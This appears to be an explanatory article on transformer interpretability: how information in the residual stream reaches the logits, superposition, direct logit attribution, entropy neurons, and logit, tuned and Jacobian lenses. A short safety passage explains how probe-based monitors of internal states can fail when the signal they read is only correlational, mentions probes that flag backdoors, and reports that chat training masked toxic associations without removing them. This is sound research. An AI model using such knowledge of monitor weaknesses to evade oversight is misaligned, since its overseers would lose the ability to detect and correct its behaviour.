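# How information inside a transformer reaches its output, and how to test whether it does

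## What it means for a transformer to hold, move and use information

The transformer is the dominant design for language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Along the way it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, from which researchers can recover a great deal of information, such as the tense of a sentence, the sport an athlete plays, or whether a request concerns tomorrow or the next century. Much of this information has no effect on the word the model produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, therefore try to find out what information a model's internal states contain and, separately, which of it reaches the output and by what steps.

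### From prompt to next word

A competent model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how one open model, Pythia 2.8B, completes prompts like this for 1,500 athletes.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 words and fragments. This prompt yields six tokens, one per word. The model has a table with one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

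From here on every token position keeps one vector of that length, the residual stream, and the model's layers work on it in turn. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

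$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Pythia differs slightly because each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input. The final vector equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component reads it. For any one input, this mostly just reweights the contributions.

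Components add to the residual stream and never overwrite it, so an MLP in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote without the layers in between having to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector, along with a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys determine a weight for each of these positions, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a linear map and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Separate parameters therefore determine where a head takes information from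 and what information it takes. In the Jordan prompt, a handful of heads at "of" put their weight on "Jordan" and move the sport to the position of "of".

Attention heads cannot read later text, so the vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about a sport or a birthplace. Google DeepMind's team could still read the sport from that vector, slightly less accurately, when the model had received only the name. The model therefore holds the sport before anything in the text makes it relevant.

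An MLP works on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which involves multiplying by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number (the original design sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplying by a second matrix to return to the length of the stream. The nonlinearity matters for recognizing Michael Jordan because neither name alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to respond to the two names together. In Pythia, five consecutive early MLPs combine the names, and by layer 6 a linear reader at "Jordan" identifies the sport correctly about 90% of the time.

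After the last layer comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix that turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. That score is the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "basketball" is 2 higher than the logit for "baseball", then "basketball" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, whether the logits are 12 and 10 or 3 and 1. The selection margin is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. If the margin is negative, the model ranks another token first.

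To predict the word after "of", the unembedding uses only the vector at "of". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, likewise notes that for any prompt, the model can produce the next token only from the last token's state. Whatever the model has worked out at "Jordan" can therefore affect this prediction only if it reaches "of" through an attention head.

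### Feature directions and superposition

How does a fact like "plays basketball" sit in a list of numbers? The usual working assumption is that a property corresponds to a direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the vector as

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is its direction. A linear reader for that feature is a second vector $b_i$, and its reading is the dot product $\langle b_i, x\rangle$. The two vectors need not coincide. A reader for "cat" has to ignore the direction for "happy", but the two directions themselves may overlap.

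A feature direction is a direction in the residual stream whose activation tracks some property of the input or the task. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more narrowly, requiring that the activation also be causally relevant to the concept's expression. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether a model uses what it represents, because the narrower one makes the answer yes by definition.

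A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $d$ features in it by using directions that are not all at right angles. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning usually absent, networks of this kind stored extra features in superposition.

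Features packed into fewer dimensions than there are features interfere with one another. Five directions spread evenly around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength produces a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ for each of its two neighbours. Sparse features are rarely active together, so the false readings seldom add up, and a nonlinear step with a negative offset can filter out small ones.

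Vectors with many dimensions have room for far more features. Suppose at most $k$ of $m$ features are active in any one text. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear readers to recover every feature to within a fixed error $\epsilon$. The construction uses random directions, any two of which overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$, so $k$ active features together cause an error below $\epsilon$. For fixed $k$, the number of features a vector can store therefore grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

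Their second result is that linear readers need close to $k^2$ dimensions, whereas older results from compressed sensing show that a nonlinear decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. A vector can therefore contain a feature in a form that a nonlinear decoder can extract and a linear reader cannot. Heads and MLPs begin by taking linear readings of the stream, so the next layer may be unable to read, at least in one step, a feature that a researcher's nonlinear decoder finds there.

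These theorems concern what a vector could store. Whether trained language models store information this way has to be tested empirically, and Barez and colleagues treat both linear directions and superposition as hypotheses. Some properties lie along curves or across several interacting subspaces. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are the most commonly cited sign of superposition, but they can also arise without it. Treating properties as linear directions is a good approximation in many settings, and most methods for testing information flow rely on it.

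### Decodable and causally used

A property is decodable from an activation if a specified method, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on activations), recovers it. The property is causally used if changing it while holding everything else fixed changes a specified output.

A letter shows the difference between holding information and using it. The postmark shows where the sender posted the letter, and in a region where most mail is local, it also predicts fairly well where the letter will end up. But the postal service delivers by the address. Reading postmarks, however skillfully, would not reveal this. Changing the postmark and the address separately would, because only a new address changes where the letter arrives.

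A neural network can carry information that its task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe recovered tense from one such network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. This was largely because the networks started from pretrained word vectors that already carried tense. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when one of the networks started from random word vectors instead.

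Those networks were not transformers, but there is at least as much reason to expect unused information in a transformer, since it too begins from word vectors and its residual stream keeps whatever later layers don't cancel. Studies of current models find the same gap between encoding information and using it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined directions that encode which broader category a concept falls under. In Qwen3 14B, the category could often be decoded reasonably well from these directions, but they had only weak control over the predicted word. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both counts. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how models represent the time scale of a request, from a day to five centuries. They found that the attention heads that encode it best are almost entirely different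 from the heads that causally use it.

If removing one copy of some information leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have used that copy, because it may hold another copy or have another route to the answer. Whether information is used also depends on the output in question. The sport stored at "Jordan" may have no effect on the next word but still affect the output ten words later, because attention heads at later positions can read it.

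### Four places where the path can break

Routing is the series of steps by which information at one layer and position affects the logits at the position where the model is predicting. If a probe detects "basketball" at the "Jordan" position but the model gives a different answer, routing could have failed in any of four places.

1. The information stays at an earlier position. Perhaps no head at "of" puts weight on "Jordan", or the heads that do carry something else across. Depth matters as well, because a head can fetch only what earlier layers have written. A fact that forms at "Jordan" in the last layer comes too late for the next word.

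2. The information reaches the final position, but nothing turns it into support for a word. The unembedding amounts to one linear reader per token, and a direction nearly at right angles to the readers for the relevant words barely moves their logits. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on transformer circuits, found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can store information in the rest, where it needs a further head or MLP to convert it. The models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* encode which way a causal relation runs and fail to express it in their yes/no answers, a gap that could open here or at the next stage.

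3. The information supports a word that loses to a rival. The logit of "basketball" goes up, and that of another token is higher still. Google DeepMind's team noticed, as an anecdote and not a measurement, that Pythia 2.8B put significant weight on "his" or "her" when it saw the athlete prompt with no worked example before it. Putting an example about golf in front improved its performance considerably. The team's guess is that the example raises the logits of all sports and leaves the lookup of the athlete much as it was.

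4. A later component removes the information. Since components can only add to the stream, removal means adding the negative of what is there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mainly to their own position and write back a reversed copy. They suggested that these components free up space in the stream, though some may delete only under certain conditions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, also list "copy suppression" heads, which push down the logit of a word that has already occurred in the text.

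All four cases look the same in the output because the expected word is missing in each. Readings at several layers and positions help tell them apart. If the sport is decodable at "Jordan" but never at "of", that suggests no head moved it. If it is decodable at "of" in the middle layers but not by the last, that suggests it was removed. Distinguishing the second case from the third requires checking whether the logit for "basketball" increased at all. The boundaries between cases are not always sharp. A head that directly lowers the logit for "basketball" has removed support for the word but may have left the fact about Jordan intact.

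The distinction matters for AI safety. One proposal for overseeing models is to monitor their internal states, for example with a probe that raises an alarm when it detects malicious intent. Such a monitor is informative about behaviour only if the signal it reads bears on behaviour. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) gives a small example from AI agents that call software tools. Across 80 pairs of runs, replacing activations in one run with those from the other shifted an internal readout of which call depends on which. The shift carried through to a later point in the run, but the agent's next call did not change in any pair. The shift was tiny, under 0.02, so the experiment does not show what a larger one would have done.

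A monitor can also use a signal that accompanies the behaviour without causing it. Barez and colleagues accept this for detection, citing probes that flag hidden backdoors in a model without any claim about cause. Such a monitor depends on a correlation that further training or unfamiliar inputs could break.

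## What the weights show about paths to the logits

Every path from an input word to a logit runs through matrices that stay fixed after training. Multiplying the matrices along a path shows where information could go, without running the model on a prompt. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for small models with attention heads and no MLPs, whose output is a sum with one term per path.

### The output as a sum over paths

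A model with no layers would multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, the product $W_U W_E$ is a table that scores every possible next token for every current token. The best such table approximates how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

One layer of heads adds more terms. Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a one at that token's vocabulary entry and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

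$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the layer. The other terms come from the heads. Head $h$ gives weight $A^h_{ij}$ to position $j$ and carries information from that position to the logits.

Two tables describe each head. The query-key circuit, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, scores how strongly each token attends to each other token, and a softmax turns those scores into the weights $A^h$. The output-value circuit, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, gives how much an attended token raises or lowers each logit. $W^h_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $W^h_{OV}$ combines its value and output weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look at the largest entries.

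Those entries can predict mistakes. Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from "in" and "at", which raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The output-value table doesn't depend on the word the head attends from, so the head must also raise the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their one-layer models. They also found that most heads copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. In one model, 10 of 12 heads copied according to a summary statistic based on eigenvalues, though they warn that the statistic only shows copying on average.

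Second-layer heads can build on first-layer heads because they read a stream that the first layer has already written to. If a second-layer head's values are computed partly from a first-layer head's output, the pair acts as one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops, with combined weights $W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. The first head's output can also enter the second head's queries or keys (Q- and K-composition), which changes the positions the second head attends to.

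Induction heads, which continue repeated text, rely on K-composition. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada". A first-layer head has copied the first "Ada" one position forward, so the key at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came just before. The query at the second "Ada" matches this key, so the induction head attends to "Lovelace" and raises the logit for "Lovelace".

To find such pairs from the weights, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of two heads and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. A software bug distorted their original chart, and the corrected one showed more composition than they had reported. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Virtual heads existed in the weights, but this model made little use of them. Its predictions got only slightly worse when the researchers held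 its attention patterns fixed and removed the two-hop terms.

### Direct logit attribution

All paths end at the unembedding, and it is common to examine only that step. If a component adds the vector $c$ to the stream at the final position, its direct logit attribution for token $v$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_v(c) = \frac{u_v \cdot c}{s}$$

where $u_v$ is the unembedding's reader for $v$ and $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation divided the stream in that run. Apart from fixed biases, the attributions of all components, together with the embedding's, add up to the token's logit. This makes the method cheap and convenient.

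The formula leaves out everything that later layers do with $c$. The first-layer head in the "Ada Lovelace" example affects the output by changing where another head attends, and the formula doesn't count that effect. A head can therefore be essential to a behaviour and still have a tiny direct attribution.

The opposite error happens when later components cancel what a head wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in its third layer write roughly the negative of what one first-layer head wrote, and together they remove about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped these six from reading the first-layer head's output, 91% of that output was still in the stream after the third layer's attention step, against 12% in a normal run. This is much firmer evidence of deletion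 than the hints Elhage and colleagues found in the weights, although it concerns one head in one small model.

Direct logit attribution can therefore credit a head for an effect that doesn't depend on the prompt. One prompt describes a cupboard and ends "either on the top or on the". The model predicts "bottom", and the method credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed that head 300 unrelated texts instead of the prompt, the credit stayed the same. The head always writes something that happens to point towards "bottom", and later heads mostly erase it.

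### A coordinate that no word reads

The formula also treats the divisor $s$ as fixed, even though every component helps determine it.

Suppose the final state is $(2, 1, 5)$. The reader for "Paris" is the first axis and the reader for "Rome" is the second, so before normalisation their logits are 2 and 1. Neither reader has a component along the third axis, so the 5 adds nothing to either logit, even though a probe could recover it perfectly.

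Most current models, however, normalise the final state before the unembedding. RMS normalisation divides it by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 1^2 + 5^2}{3}} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$$

Without the third coordinate, $s$ would be $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.291$.

| Final state | Divisor | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.291 | 1.549 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
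| (2, 1, 5) | 3.162 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The third coordinate shrinks the logit gap from 0.775 to 0.316. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 68% to 58%. "Paris" still ranks first, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot reverse their order. The output would therefore stay the same if the model always picked its top token, but "Rome" would appear more often if it sampled.

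Suppose a single component wrote $(0, 0, 5)$. Its direct logit attribution is zero for both words, but removing it and recomputing the normalisation raises the logit for "Paris" by 0.917 and for "Rome" by 0.458. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this comparison for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The average error of direct logit attribution was about 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant divisor, and the error fell to zero.

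*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) similarly separates directions that bear on an answer from those that don't. For a question about a speaker's emotion, it isolates the three dimensions of the final state that can directly change the answer options' relative logits. Information about emotion can also lie outside these dimensions, where it doesn't directly affect the relative logits.

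### Neurons that regulate confidence

Trained models use something close to the third coordinate. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly GPT-2 Small's unembedding responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions in the stream. The response drops almost to zero for the last dozen or so. A few neurons in the final MLP have unusually large output weights and write almost entirely into those directions. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out.

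To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They found such neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. As in the example, the model's top prediction rarely changed. The separation is only approximate, because real unembeddings still respond slightly to these directions and GPT-2's normalisation adds a fixed bias after dividing.

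These neurons seem to limit the damage from confident mistakes. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage repeats, and one entropy neuron reduces that confidence. Capping the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy of the passage cut the output's entropy on the second copy by up to 70%. The neuron's effect slightly increases the loss when the model is right but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Induction heads help to activate the neuron, although *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the tests of this link covered only exact repetition. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence by directly raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is.

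Baroni and colleagues' modified models provide an independent check, because their constant divisor should disable entropy neurons. As expected, setting the top three entropy neurons in the modified GPT-2 Medium to their average values no longer affected prediction error. The model was also overconfident, though the researchers suspect that this had other causes too.

Chat training changes how confident models are, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after it, so they probably don't explain the change. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling entropy neurons makes a model switch between answering from the prompt and answering from stored knowledge more often than disabling random neurons does. A different answer requires a different ranking of tokens, so these neurons sometimes affect more than confidence. *Dense SAE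 Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that write to directions the unembedding nearly ignores. Removing some of them shifted entropy far more than removing random features did, but removing others did almost nothing, so writing to these directions doesn't guarantee an effect.

All of this concerns the end of the network. A later head or MLP can still read information in earlier layers that the unembedding cannot. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) reports an experiment that shuffled the contents of the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least between positions in four middle-to-late layers of Qwen3-8B. The test passages contained a false fact that contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The model preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time before the shuffle and 22% after it. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do equal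 damage to general text prediction, left the figure at 81%. Accuracy on yes/no questions about stored facts fell by at most two percentage points. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%.

A direction's distance from the output words is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it. We need to know which other matrices read the direction, and we can also measure this from the weights. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) scores each coordinate of the residual stream by how much of it lies in directions that have almost no effect on a given matrix's output.

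### Why path sums depend on the input

Expanding a model into paths works because matrices are linear, meaning that applying a matrix to a sum gives the sum of the separate results. MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, break this rule because they include a nonlinear step. Suppose two paths deliver 3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron outputs 1 when it receives both, but its outputs for each path alone are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each path's contribution therefore depends on what the other delivers.

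Attention has a similar problem because a head's weights over positions sum to one, so a better match elsewhere in the text lowers the weight on "Jordan" even if nothing at "Jordan" has changed. To avoid this, Elhage and colleagues record the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed in a second. If the model has no MLPs and normalisation is ignored, the logits are then exactly linear in the tokens, but only for the prompt that produced those weights. Normalisation rescales every path by a number that depends on the whole state, which makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

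One response is to approximate each layer by a linear map around the state it actually receives. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change in the input to layer $\ell$ alters its output, and multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers traces that change to the end. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 text samples. They summarised each product by its effective rank,

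$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the amounts by which the product stretches different directions. If it stretched seven directions equally and flattened all others, the effective rank would be 7.

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank from first layer to last was 6.7. It was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. OLMo's value before training was about 326, so the model learned this narrowing. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that this caps the number of independent features that can travel from embedding to logit in one pass. That seems too strong, because effective rank gives little weight to directions that the layers transmit weakly, and weak transmission may be enough to change a close decision. The calculation also gave each layer a single token, so every head could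 attend only to that token. It therefore leaves out movement between positions, including the step that carries the sport from "Jordan" to "of".

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, keep the sum over paths and account for the error separately. If all $L$ layers were linear, the model would be exactly a sum of $2^L$ paths, since a path can go through each layer or skip it. Real layers are nonlinear, so they approximate them with jets, which are Taylor approximations cut off after a chosen number of terms. When several inputs enter a nonlinear layer together, they approximate the layer around each input separately and take a weighted average of the results. They put the approximation error into a remainder, so the paths and the remainder always add up to the original model.

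For the neuron that received 3 and −2, a first-order approximation around 3 gives the correct output of 1, so the method should put all its weight on that approximation. If the inputs were 2 and −3, the correct output would be 0, and the weight would have to go to the approximation around −3. The expansion can be exact for networks of such neurons, but the right weights depend on the input. In full language models, the approximated logits often point in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.993 in one GPT-Neo example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion isn't unique and that the remainder need not shrink as they add terms. A close match to the output also doesn't establish that the chosen paths produced it.

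Weights can therefore show which paths exist, what each would contribute if active, and which directions a component can barely read. Finding which paths are active on a particular prompt requires running the model, because that depends on attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation, which are computed only during a run.

Chen and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. Using only the weights, they extracted the word pairs that the models' shortest paths favour and added up the scores of the toxic ones. Chat training hardly changed this total, which went from 0.0345 to 0.0338, but the score on ToxiGen, a standard toxicity test, fell from 21.25 to zero. They infer that the training masked toxic associations without erasing them. Tests with prompts designed to provoke toxic text support this, since toxicity on the hardest prompts fell only from 88% to 84%. The word-pair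 table alone could not have shown which prompts would bring the associations out.

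## Reading intermediate layers as output words

The simplest way to inspect a running model is to treat the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. The unembedding normally turns the final vector into a score for every token, but a researcher can also apply it to the vector from, say, layer 10. Researchers call such methods lenses. A lens gives a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

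### Three lenses

All three of the main lenses fit one formula:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are a matrix and an offset for layer $\ell$. The lenses differ in how $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are chosen.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the vector unchanged ($M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero), so the readout is what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens were loose continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

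This only works if a layer stores concepts along the directions that the unembedding reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer can use whatever directions suit the layers after it, and only the last few have to line up with the unembedding. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. Their tuned lens instead fits $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output probabilities as closely as possible. It produced sensible predictions in much earlier layers.

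The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It has no offset, and its matrix is an average derivative:

$$M_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative describes how a tiny change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Unlike the Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed, it includes the effects of one position on another. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, which smooths out effects specific to one prompt. The readout therefore ranks words by how strongly the vector tends to make the model output them, now or later, and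 *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against taking it as a prediction of the next token. On the spider prompt, "spiders" was the top token at layers 22 to 24, a few layers before the logit lens first showed "spider".

### Why a fitted map skips to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings.

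Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He treats the tuned lens as a linear regression, which finds what usually appears at the final layer when a concept is present earlier, including everything later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, which is usually too small to trigger those later computations.

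To see the difference, suppose one coordinate $h$ is 1 in the 1% of texts that are about spiders and 0 in all others. Later layers copy $h$ into the score for "spider" and set the score for "eight" to $10\max(0, h - 0.5)$.

| Map from $h$ to the score | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | 1 | 5 |
| Average derivative | 1 | 0.1 |

As $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the score for "eight" rises from 0 to 5, so the fitted slope is 5. The derivative is 10 in spider texts and 0 everywhere else, so its average is 0.1. On a spider text, the fitted map therefore ranks "eight" first and the average derivative ranks "spider" first.

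The result depends on spiders being rare. If half of all texts were about spiders, the average derivative for "eight" would also be 5. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out the general relationship using a version of Stein's lemma, by which the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit when the input is Gaussian. The two differ when the later layers are nonlinear and the activations are far from Gaussian, as those of rare features are. Nanda's contrast therefore describes rare concepts well but is not a general law about regression.

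Other measurements from Gurnee and colleagues fit this account. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at predicting Claude's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

They then built six sets of prompts that require an unspoken step, a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both other lenses even with an average computed from only 10 text samples. Nanda notes that versions of it that count only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, so most of the gain comes from including later positions.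 For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Michael Jordan" but quite likely to appear later in the sentence.

### What appears at which depth

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise for about the first 38% of the layers. From there to about 92%, it tends to name abstract concepts, and in the last few layers it switches to the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through copying the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the next fragment of the word.

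The early noise could be a fault of the lens, since an average derivative may be a poor summary of so many remaining layers. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at that depth without using the lens, by blending the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the vector at the blended position moved smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something in the model therefore changes around that depth, but the earlier layers may still contain nameable concepts in a form the lens cannot read.

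Nanda's team found similar but less tidy bands in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They also repeated the tests for unspoken steps with new prompts. The multilingual and typo tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to experimental error or to the model being weaker.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

One outside attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, and in early layers its median rank for that token was in the thousands. On GPT-2 Medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a negligible amount. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead.

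The next-token result is weak evidence against the method, because the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at that task in Claude too. The result for later tokens is stronger evidence, because later words are part of what the lens is meant to capture.

Model size could be part of the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and say they don't know whether small ones have the same structure. Another outside reproduction reported five of the paper's six headline findings in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most clearly in the largest. The method therefore seems to work in models much smaller than Claude, but the smallest of the four is still about 12 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

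The fitting procedure also affected the results. Increasing the number of text samples from the initial 30 to 150 changed little, but leaving out the first 32 positions of each sample improved the typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. A few extreme positions at the start had evidently distorted the average. The logit lens still performed better at every layer, but it works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for another lens to correct.

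In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrix appeared to reverse the result, with the lens scoring better at 7 of 11 layers. But this version had only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can score well by listing common tokens whatever the input. None of these tests looked for unspoken steps, where the Jacobian lens did best in Claude, so it is still unknown whether it helps with them in GPT-2.

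### Information that nobody asked for

Lenses concern the layers before the output, but the final logits also contain more than the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three models that accept pictures and asked one-word questions of the form "Is there a bicycle in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image, first from the model's internal states and then from its highest final logits. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

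| Property | Guessing | Best internal layer | Top 2 logits | Top 70 or so | Top 500 or so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object asked about | 12% | 85% | 14% | 85% | 85% |
| Size of the object asked about | 50% | 89% | 56% | 81% | 87% |
| Whether a photo includes a person | 50% | 94% | 50% | 73% | 92% |

The first two rows use computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the last uses ordinary photographs with questions about something other than people. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", carry almost no information about the object's colour, and the probe found none about the person. A few hundred more logits carry nearly as much information as the best internal layer.

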